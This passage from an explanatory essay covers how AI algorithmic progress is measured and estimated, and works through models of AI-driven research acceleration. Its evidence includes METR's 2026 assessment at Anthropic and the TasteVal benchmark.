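The opposing case rests mainly on AI's track record. Transformers went from 5 percent to 97.6 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier in 14 months, and no discovery about the brain drove the gain. The BabyLM contest is a more direct test. In its first round, in 2023, many teams imitated childhood by giving their models simple text first and harder text later, and this mostly failed. The winners improved the network's design instead. On the contest's own tests, their models, trained on no more than 100 million words, beat models trained on trillions. Robots may get the data they lack from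 simulators and from pooling data across fleets.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. If the present design has reached a limit, AI needs a new idea, but that idea need not come from a brain. Genewein and colleagues list a paradigm shift as one of their four routes to superintelligence, and such a shift could come from mathematics, engineering or the models' own research.

An experiment could distinguish between the two claims. Researchers would add a mechanism from the brain, such as the fast and slow memories, to a standard model. They would compare the result with the same model without the mechanism, and with one given an ordinary engineering fix that uses as much compute. If only the version with the brain's mechanism could work at a job for a year, learning every day and forgetting nothing important, Zador and colleagues would have strong evidence. If the engineering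 fix did as well, or if a larger model managed without either, the evidence would favour Sutton. A resemblance to the brain that is only noticed afterwards shouldn't count for either side, because engineers and evolution can reach the same solution independently.

Until someone runs such tests, the record favours the view that ideas from the brain are useful but not necessary. The case for needing them is strongest in physical skill. A robot that could make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, with no neuroscience in its design, would greatly weaken that case.

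## Measuring how fast algorithms improve

A model's score on a test like FrontierMath can rise because its developers found better methods, used more computing power, or both. A forecaster needs to separate these causes because more computing power takes more chips, electricity and money, while a better method makes existing chips more useful.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. To measure it, choose a level of performance, find how much compute the old and new methods need to reach it, and divide:

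gain = compute with the old method ÷ compute with the new method

If the old method needs 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, the gain is a factor of 3. "Method" here means everything except the compute: the network design, the training procedure and usually the data.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison of algorithmic and hardware progress on a class of logic problems called SAT. Researchers ran 2019 programs on 1999 computers, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

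A gain *G* over *t* years converts into an annual rate and a halving time, the time in which the compute needed falls by half:

annual factor = *G*^(1/*t*)

halving time = *t* × ln 2 ÷ ln *G*

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, provide a good example. They started from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. On a large set of labelled photographs, the right label was among its top five guesses 79.1 percent of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet. A 2019 network called EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as many operations per pass, so the gain was 44-fold. Over seven years:

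44^(1/7) ≈ 1.72 per year

7 × 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 44 ≈ 15.4 months

Hernandez and Brown report 16 months. Over the same period, the original Moore's law rate would have made hardware 11 times more efficient.

The result depends on fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Smoothing the schedule that sets how strongly a network adjusts its weights often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* points out that choosing an easier accuracy target makes the improvement look smaller.

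Annualising a gain measured over a short interval can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or 244 million-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses this example to warn against fitting lines to a handful of models.

### Estimates from existing language models

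Retraining hundreds of old language models would be very expensive, so Ho and colleagues used statistics instead. They collected results for 231 models, which had all taken the same tests of predicting text. A model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, depends on its number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens *D* in its training data:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

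Here *E* is the error that remains however large the model is, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. To allow for better methods, they multiplied *N* and *D* by factors that grow at a steady rate each year, as if newer models had more parameters and more data than they really do. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so the two growth rates add. If the need for parameters halved every 24 months and the need for data every 12, the need for compute would halve every 8:

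1 ÷ (1/24 + 1/12) = 8

Their actual estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14. Rounded to eight months, this is 2.83-fold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the total at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. (At 2.83-fold a year, it takes only 9.6 years to reach 22,000, so this is a cautious figure for the whole period.)

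The fit assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. But some have better methods, and if those developers also use more compute, the fit may attribute gains to the wrong cause. Anson Ho, who worked on the study, acknowledges in Epoch AI's article that if Parker Whitfill's criticism of this assumption is right, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

Tests also become too easy within a year or two. To address this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. The model's predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, reaching 50 percent when the two are equal. Researchers can then compare two models even if they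 never took the same test.

The next step was to relate capability to training compute *F*:

capability = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

The slope *k* is the benefit from more compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

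*e*^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 per year

This estimate is very uncertain because *k* is in the exponent. Using one Llama family at a time gives central estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. The estimate also assumes that *k* stays the same as algorithms improve, which rules out any algorithm that helps large models more than small ones.

### Rebuilding the gains from their parts

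Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by investigating which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

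Most of the gains were small. A better way of keeping the network's internal values within a steady range gave a 1.87-fold gain, and a better rule for updating the weights gave 1.67-fold. A newer way of representing token order gave 1.44-fold, and a different function inside each artificial neuron gave 1.17-fold. The schedule for the size of weight updates made less than a 5 percent difference.

The gains from separate changes also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running memory. If the separate gains multiplied, the transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient, but they measured only 7.9 times. By the same calculation, four changes made since the first transformers of 2017 should have given a 3.55-fold gain, but together they gave only 1.33-fold. They compare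 this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T did because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much the modern engine contributes.

Even including published estimates for better data and ways of splitting text into tokens, and for mixture-of-experts designs, the total at this small scale came to about 76-fold, nearly 300 times less than 22,000.

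To look for the rest, the team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each type:

loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^−*α*

*C* is the training compute, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. A larger *α* means the loss falls faster as compute grows. The value of *α* was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for a transformer with 2017-style components and 0.093 for a modern one. The move from LSTMs to transformers therefore raised *α* a lot, and the newer components barely changed it.

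That difference makes the gain depend on compute. Setting the LSTM's loss equal to that of a 2017-style transformer trained with *C* FLOP, and using the fitted values of *A*, gives

gain ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.328

The transformer is about 14 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁶ FLOP and about 1,300 times as efficient at 10²² FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles its advantage, even with no new algorithms.

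The other change that depends on scale is how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that size and data should grow about equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a formula under which the newer rule makes almost no difference at 10¹⁸ FLOP but gives a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level of compute the study assigns to 2023.

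At that level, the move from LSTMs to transformers trained by Kaplan's rule accounts for a 352-fold gain, and all the changes that don't depend on scale account for 2.6-fold:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The study gives 3,360 before rounding. Because the factors multiply, their shares have to be measured in logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes make up

ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln 3,360 ≈ 0.88

or 88 percent of the gains the team could account for. Over eleven years, 3,360-fold is about 2.1-fold a year, and it leaves a gap of 6.5-fold to the 22,000.

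### The baseline and the compute level

A single number can't describe a method's advantage if that advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function *f*(*C*), so that the new method needs only *C* ÷ *f*(*C*) compute to match what the old method achieves with *C*. The function is constant if the new method helps equally at every scale.

Suppose a company trains one model a year, using the same mixture-of-experts transformer design each time and steadily more compute. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while its efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays the same, because the study treats that advantage as a constant factor of two. Both measurements are correct, but a forecaster who sees the 63 percent growth might expect next year's methods to be much better than this year's, even though the company has changed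 only the size of its training runs.

The estimated gain depends as much on the compute level as on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might have given only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in hardware. Companies with large budgets benefited far more. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the fitted curves give a total gain of about 160-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.1-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar calculation for 2017 to 2025, using earlier, higher figures from the study. Holding compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP lengthened the halving time from about 7 months to about 13, and most of the remaining progress still came from the single change from LSTMs to transformers.

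This affects proposals to limit the size of training runs. Suppose a government bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a dangerous capability now takes 10²⁵ FLOP. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 3-fold, developers could reach the capability within the limit in about 2.1 years, and at 60-fold in less than seven months. At 1.6-fold, it would take almost five years. Forethought argues that a compute limit would work better than people expected, because it would also slow much of the algorithmic progress.

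### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about 1/14,000 as many as the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 result extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude.

A small error in the slope becomes a large error in the estimated gain when extrapolated that far. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer slopes by 25 percent in each direction, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed at its measured value. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain at both ends of that range, so that conclusion is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

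The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. The study included no experiments on data, covered methods only up to 2023 and left out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models alone improved performance about as much as using ten times the compute in the first stage of training would.

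Some of these omissions could make scale more important. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, but Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, both growing with compute. However, Epoch AI's article notes that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone.

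### Measurements from 2026

Better data may explain some of that improvement. To test this, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a public model design and a public collection of text for each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They tested what the models could do, because losses on different collections of text are not comparable. Better data gave a 12-fold gain, and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain.

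As with the ablations, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. That product is 44 (12 × 3.7), but Patel and Han measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year for data and design together, or about 15-fold over six years. They warn that careful data filtering may help small models more than large ones, and that many design improvements mainly made very large training runs possible.

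In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used statistics to separate four influences on a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning: training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to the model. Shared progress gave a 7.5-fold gain between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart. This is roughly 3.4-fold a year.

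At the frontier, however, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The best model of the last period used about 5,000 times as much compute as the best of the first. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score, 15 percent on the test after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold.

This 50-fold fall does not necessarily contradict the slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale, because "small" refers to very different amounts of compute in the two studies. The efficient models that Mertens and colleagues describe used about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, tens of thousands of times as much as the LSTM experiments. They could also benefit from better data and from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation looks extremely efficient if only the small model's compute is counted. Epoch AI's article gives the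 example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. This apparent 33-fold gain is available only to someone who already has the teacher.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got an improvement of 2.5-fold a year. In Epoch AI's article, Ho's best guess is about 10-fold a year, including post-training, and he gives an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

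| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | retrained image networks, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | statistics on text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 combined benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 |
| Mertens and colleagues | progress shared between developers, 2023–2024 | 3.4 | – |
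| Patel and Han | retrained small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| Tadepalli | pool of four estimates | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |

The ranges are not directly comparable because the one for Gundlach and colleagues covers only errors in the slope, and the one for Patel and Han covers only noise in their measurements. The experiments give lower rates than most of the statistical estimates, partly because they use small models and leave out post-training. A rate of 2 to 6 a year is reasonable for the compute needed to train a model of fixed ability, but the evidence doesn't rule out 10. These rates are historical, and future rates could differ if AI systems do more of the research.

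### Training, running and price

All the rates in the table are for training, except for part of Tadepalli's pool. The compute needed to run a finished model can change at a different rate, and the price users pay at yet another.

Training efficiency and inference efficiency can move in opposite directions. Reasoning models get more out of a given amount of training, but they use more compute per answer because they generate extra tokens. Distillation takes extra compute during training and produces a smaller model that needs less compute to run.

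For running costs, Tadepalli uses an estimate from an earlier study by Gundlach and colleagues that the compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has fallen 3.2-fold a year. The study took the prices of models with public weights and divided out the improvement in hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating this as confirmation of the similar rates for training, because it attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, which needs a larger model to learn from.

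Prices have fallen faster than running compute. Genewein and colleagues cite falls of 5- to 10-fold a year for a fixed score in one study, and 13-fold on average in another. Hardware that improves 1.5-fold a year and running efficiency that improves 3-fold would together explain

1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold

The remaining factor, between 1.1 and 2.9, could come from better use of the chips and from companies competing on price. Price cuts due to competition stop once profit margins are gone, so a forecaster shouldn't extend the full 13-fold rate for many years.

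The gap between the fall in price and the gain in efficiency was even larger for image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found that the number of operations needed to match a later network, ResNet-50, had fallen 10-fold. In a public contest to train a network to that level as cheaply as possible, the cost fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. Better algorithms were only part of the reason, since entrants also used newer chips, paid less for cloud computing and kept the chips busier.

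Genewein and colleagues round the 4.5-fold annual fall in running costs down to 4. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $244,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. These savings apply only to the same job done at today's quality. Users who always want the newest model may save nothing, because more advanced models may need much more compute.

### Effective compute

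Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A company with 1,000 chips and a threefold gain can do as much as one with 3,000 chips and the old methods. Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual growth factors: 1.5 for computing per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithms.

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10, which they call conservative. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives faster growth for the largest training runs, with physical compute growing about 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2- to 6-fold, or 10- to 30-fold combined.

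Multiplying the rates assumes that each would stay the same if the others changed. If some of the gain from algorithms needs growing compute, that is wrong. The LSTM and transformer curves allow a rough test. Hardware and spending together raise physical compute 3.75-fold a year. If current methods gain from scale as transformers did over LSTMs, this growth alone raises algorithmic efficiency by

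3.75^0.328 ≈ 1.54-fold

New ideas would then contribute a factor of 3 ÷ 1.54, or about 1.95, to the threefold annual gain. If compute grew more slowly, the gain from new ideas would continue, but the remaining 1.54-fold gain would shrink.

| | Physical compute, growth per year | Effective compute after 5 years, gains independent of scale | Effective compute after 5 years, gains partly dependent on scale |
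|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and spending both keep growing | 3.75-fold | 180,000-fold | 180,000-fold |
| Only hardware keeps improving | 1.5-fold | 1,800-fold | 410-fold |
| Compute stays fixed | none | 240-fold | 28-fold |

While the trend continues, the two assumptions give the same forecast, so they are hard to distinguish using past growth. With compute fixed, their forecasts differ by a factor of nearly nine after five years. Even a 28-fold gain assumes that researchers keep finding new ideas at the same rate and that algorithms can still improve that much.

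Progress could slow even more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme model in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In this model, once compute stops growing, capabilities rise until the algorithms reach the limit of what that compute can support, and then stagnate. But during a long compute shortage, researchers might put more effort into methods that suit small training runs, as many university laboratories already do.

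Forethought points out that scale-dependent methods could also make future progress faster than past progress would lead us to expect. Some of these methods may give no visible benefit until training runs reach a certain size, so larger runs could reveal improvements that nobody can detect today. A transformer with a 1,000-fold advantage would be easy to recognise even if it were badly built.

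## When AI does the improving

People did nearly all of the research behind past algorithmic progress. Once AI systems do a large share of such research, better AI could speed it up, which would in turn produce better AI. Forecasters could then no longer simply extend the past rate of progress.

### The feedback argument

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people could, and that one could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He argued that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the first such machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. But his argument doesn't rule out that each improvement could be smaller than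 the one before, in which case progress could level off.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, turned the idea into equations in 1985. He supposed that a fixed sum buys machine researchers every year, and that computers get cheaper faster when more researchers work on them. The same sum then buys more researchers each year, who bring prices down faster. Genewein and colleagues credit Solomonoff with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth in AI. Unlike exponential growth, which has a constant rate and never reaches infinity, hyperbolic growth has a rate that rises with the quantity itself, so the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would stop holding before then.

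Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the simplest version in a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. Suppose that researchers need two years of their own time to double the speed of computers, and that the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, and so on:

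2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The tenth doubling takes about 34 hours and the twentieth takes two minutes.

This sum is finite because of the strong assumptions that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, the whole job speeds up along with the researchers, the researchers move to the new machines immediately, and no physical limit intervenes.

The assumption of equal effort was false for chips long before AI could help. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. With a doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014, that means each one took about 1.14 times as much work as the one before. The researchers in Yudkowsky's example double their speed each time, so each doubling would still take only 1.14 ÷ 2, or 0.57, times as long as the last:

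2 ÷ (1 − 0.57) ≈ 4.7 years

Harder problems alone would therefore postpone the end of the series by only about eight months.

The first assumption needed to keep the sum finite is that everything speeds up. A factory needs about three months to turn a blank wafer into advanced chips, but the fourth doubling allows only three months for design, manufacturing and everything else. Suppose the two years of the first doubling consist of 21 months of thinking and three months in the factory, and only the thinking gets faster. The doublings then take 24, 13.5, 8.3 and 5.6 months, and approach three months each. The total time now grows without limit, so the speed never becomes infinite. But doubling every three months still multiplies the speed by 16 each year.

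Better algorithms don't need a new chip factory, which is one reason recent versions of the argument concentrate on software. Software improvements still involve some waiting, because training a large model can take weeks or months.

### When growth speeds up and when it fades

A software version needs a measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. One more doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the previous one. If the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers after each doubling, and those researchers get twice as much done, the time per doubling changes by a factor of

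2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

Growth speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. It slows down if *r* is below 1. At exactly 1, efficiency keeps doubling at a steady rate.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers work on it. The doublings take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the infinite series would fit into 41 months. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last, and the doublings take 12, 24, 48 and 96 months. Software still improves, but the research needed for each doubling grows faster than the number of researchers.

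Nobody knows *r* well enough to tell which case applies. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both examples. *r* can also change, since researchers may use up the easy improvements first.

### Whether scarce compute blocks the speed-up

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, combines the two:

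research output = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

*L* is research labour, by people or AI, and *C* is the compute available for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain in labour can mean the company would do equally well without AI if its technical staff got four hours of work done in every hour. On Greenblatt's formula, that gain multiplies research output by only 4^0.55, or about 2.1, unless compute grows too.

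This makes the condition for accelerating growth stricter. If experiment compute is fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises research output by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, so *r* must exceed 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. If *r* is 2, growth still accelerates, but the first three doublings take 12, 11.6 and 11.2 months. Ten doublings, about a 1,000-fold gain, take 103 months instead of 40. If *r* is 1.5, the shortage of compute makes growth slow down instead of speeding up.

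Greenblatt's formula may also be too optimistic, because it lets extra labour make up for any shortage of compute. With 1,000 times the labour and the same compute, research output rises 45-fold. An alternative is

research output = 1 ÷ (0.55/*L* + 0.45/*C*)

which has the same form as Amdahl's law. Both formulas give similar results for small changes, but here 1,000 times the labour raises output only 2.2-fold, and no amount of labour can do better. The dispute is largely about which formula is closer to the truth when labour becomes very cheap.

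In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour can replace compute in AI research. In their basic model, it readily could. When they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, labour and compute were each of little use without the other. The data were too limited to show which model is right.

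People who expect a compute bottleneck can point out that researchers with little compute may never discover the methods that mainly help large models. Better algorithms ease the shortage by reducing the compute needed for a given experiment, but this doesn't help much if the experiments that matter keep getting larger.

The other side replies that researchers can choose their experiments better. In TasteVal, a benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), AI models that chose experiments more skilfully needed less GPU time to reach the same result. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking could replace some experiments. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It became 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, but the total cost rose 53 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from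 0.86 to 2.18, so the true gain could be zero. Researchers can also save compute by skipping experiments whose results they can predict confidently. When asked to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing the previous experiment's score and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In November 2026 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount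 and AI use, and held about 15 interviews.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

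METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. If so, software must have sped up by more than a factor of two, because it accounts for only part of total progress. The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use for the whole field, 3.75-fold a year for physical compute and 3-fold for algorithms, give a rough idea. Growth rates that multiply add up in logarithms, so doubling the total rate while leaving compute unchanged takes

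(2 × ln 11.25 − ln 3.75) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 3.2

Software would have to improve 3.2 times as fast as before, or about 34-fold a year instead of 3-fold. Such a large change is a good reason to consider other explanations for part of the rise in scores. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated since 2023 on three of four public measures of AI ability, apparently because of reasoning models, whose scores improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new type of model can produce an acceleration like this even if people do all the research.

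METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. AI helped mostly by assisting human researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Evidence from Anthropic's staff points the same way but is hard to convert into a rate of progress. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that staff who used the most capable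 internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. Under Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the labour produces 3.9 times the research output if compute stays fixed. The staff ratings came from informal polls and interviews, and people can easily misjudge how long a task would have taken without help.

Karthik Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. If labour and experiment compute grew in proportion, labour would account for 55 percent of the extra growth under Greenblatt's formula, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. However, he infers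 the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, not its records. And if Anthropic bought that compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still partly the cause of the resulting acceleration.

Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw but could not describe estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, among other things. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

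The redactions matter most for the dispute over compute. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that it saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would be a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information arrived, and it was not confident in its final view. Readers who can't see the evidence therefore have a reason to take a continued speed-up seriously, but little help in estimating *r* or choosing between the two formulas.

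### Google DeepMind and TasteVal

A month before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

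The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded different in an interview published on November 29. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He gave no new measurement of the rate, so the October figures remain the better evidence on speed.

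TasteVal covers a much smaller part of research. In each of its eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, the AI model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second model, which stays the same in every test, writes the code and runs the experiments. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best expert attempt at each task for comparison. A model scores 2 if it reaches a given result in half the GPU time the expert needed.

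The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. This efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

Progress in the models' final results did not accelerate: performance, measured by solution quality after the full 40 hours, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. A model that matches the expert's result in 17 hours instead of 40 is much more efficient, but it finishes only slightly ahead if it makes little progress in the remaining 23 hours. A forecast based on efficiency alone would not account for that late slowdown.

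The tasks are also easier to measure than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They found no components new to the literature in 540 of the models' official solutions, and most of the successful solutions combined known methods. The human experts didn't invent any new components either. These results don't show whether the models could keep a long series of improvements going once the known methods run out.

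Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecast of AI development. The estimated chance of runaway growth from better choice of experiments alone rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that efficiency grows as fast in large-scale research as in single-GPU tasks.

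### How the findings fit together

| | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR | growth of benchmark scores at Anthropic | about twice as fast as before October 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | growth of its own capability index | no significant speed-up |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | GPU time needed to match an expert's result | halving every three months |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | quality of the result after 40 GPU hours | no speed-up |

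The two companies may have progressed at different rates. They have different models, staff and compute, and each used its own index. METR's estimate also fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers, which suggests that the acceleration was weaker elsewhere or that Anthropic's earlier rate was unusually low. METR also counted Anthropic's unreleased models, so its result would be hard to reproduce from public releases.

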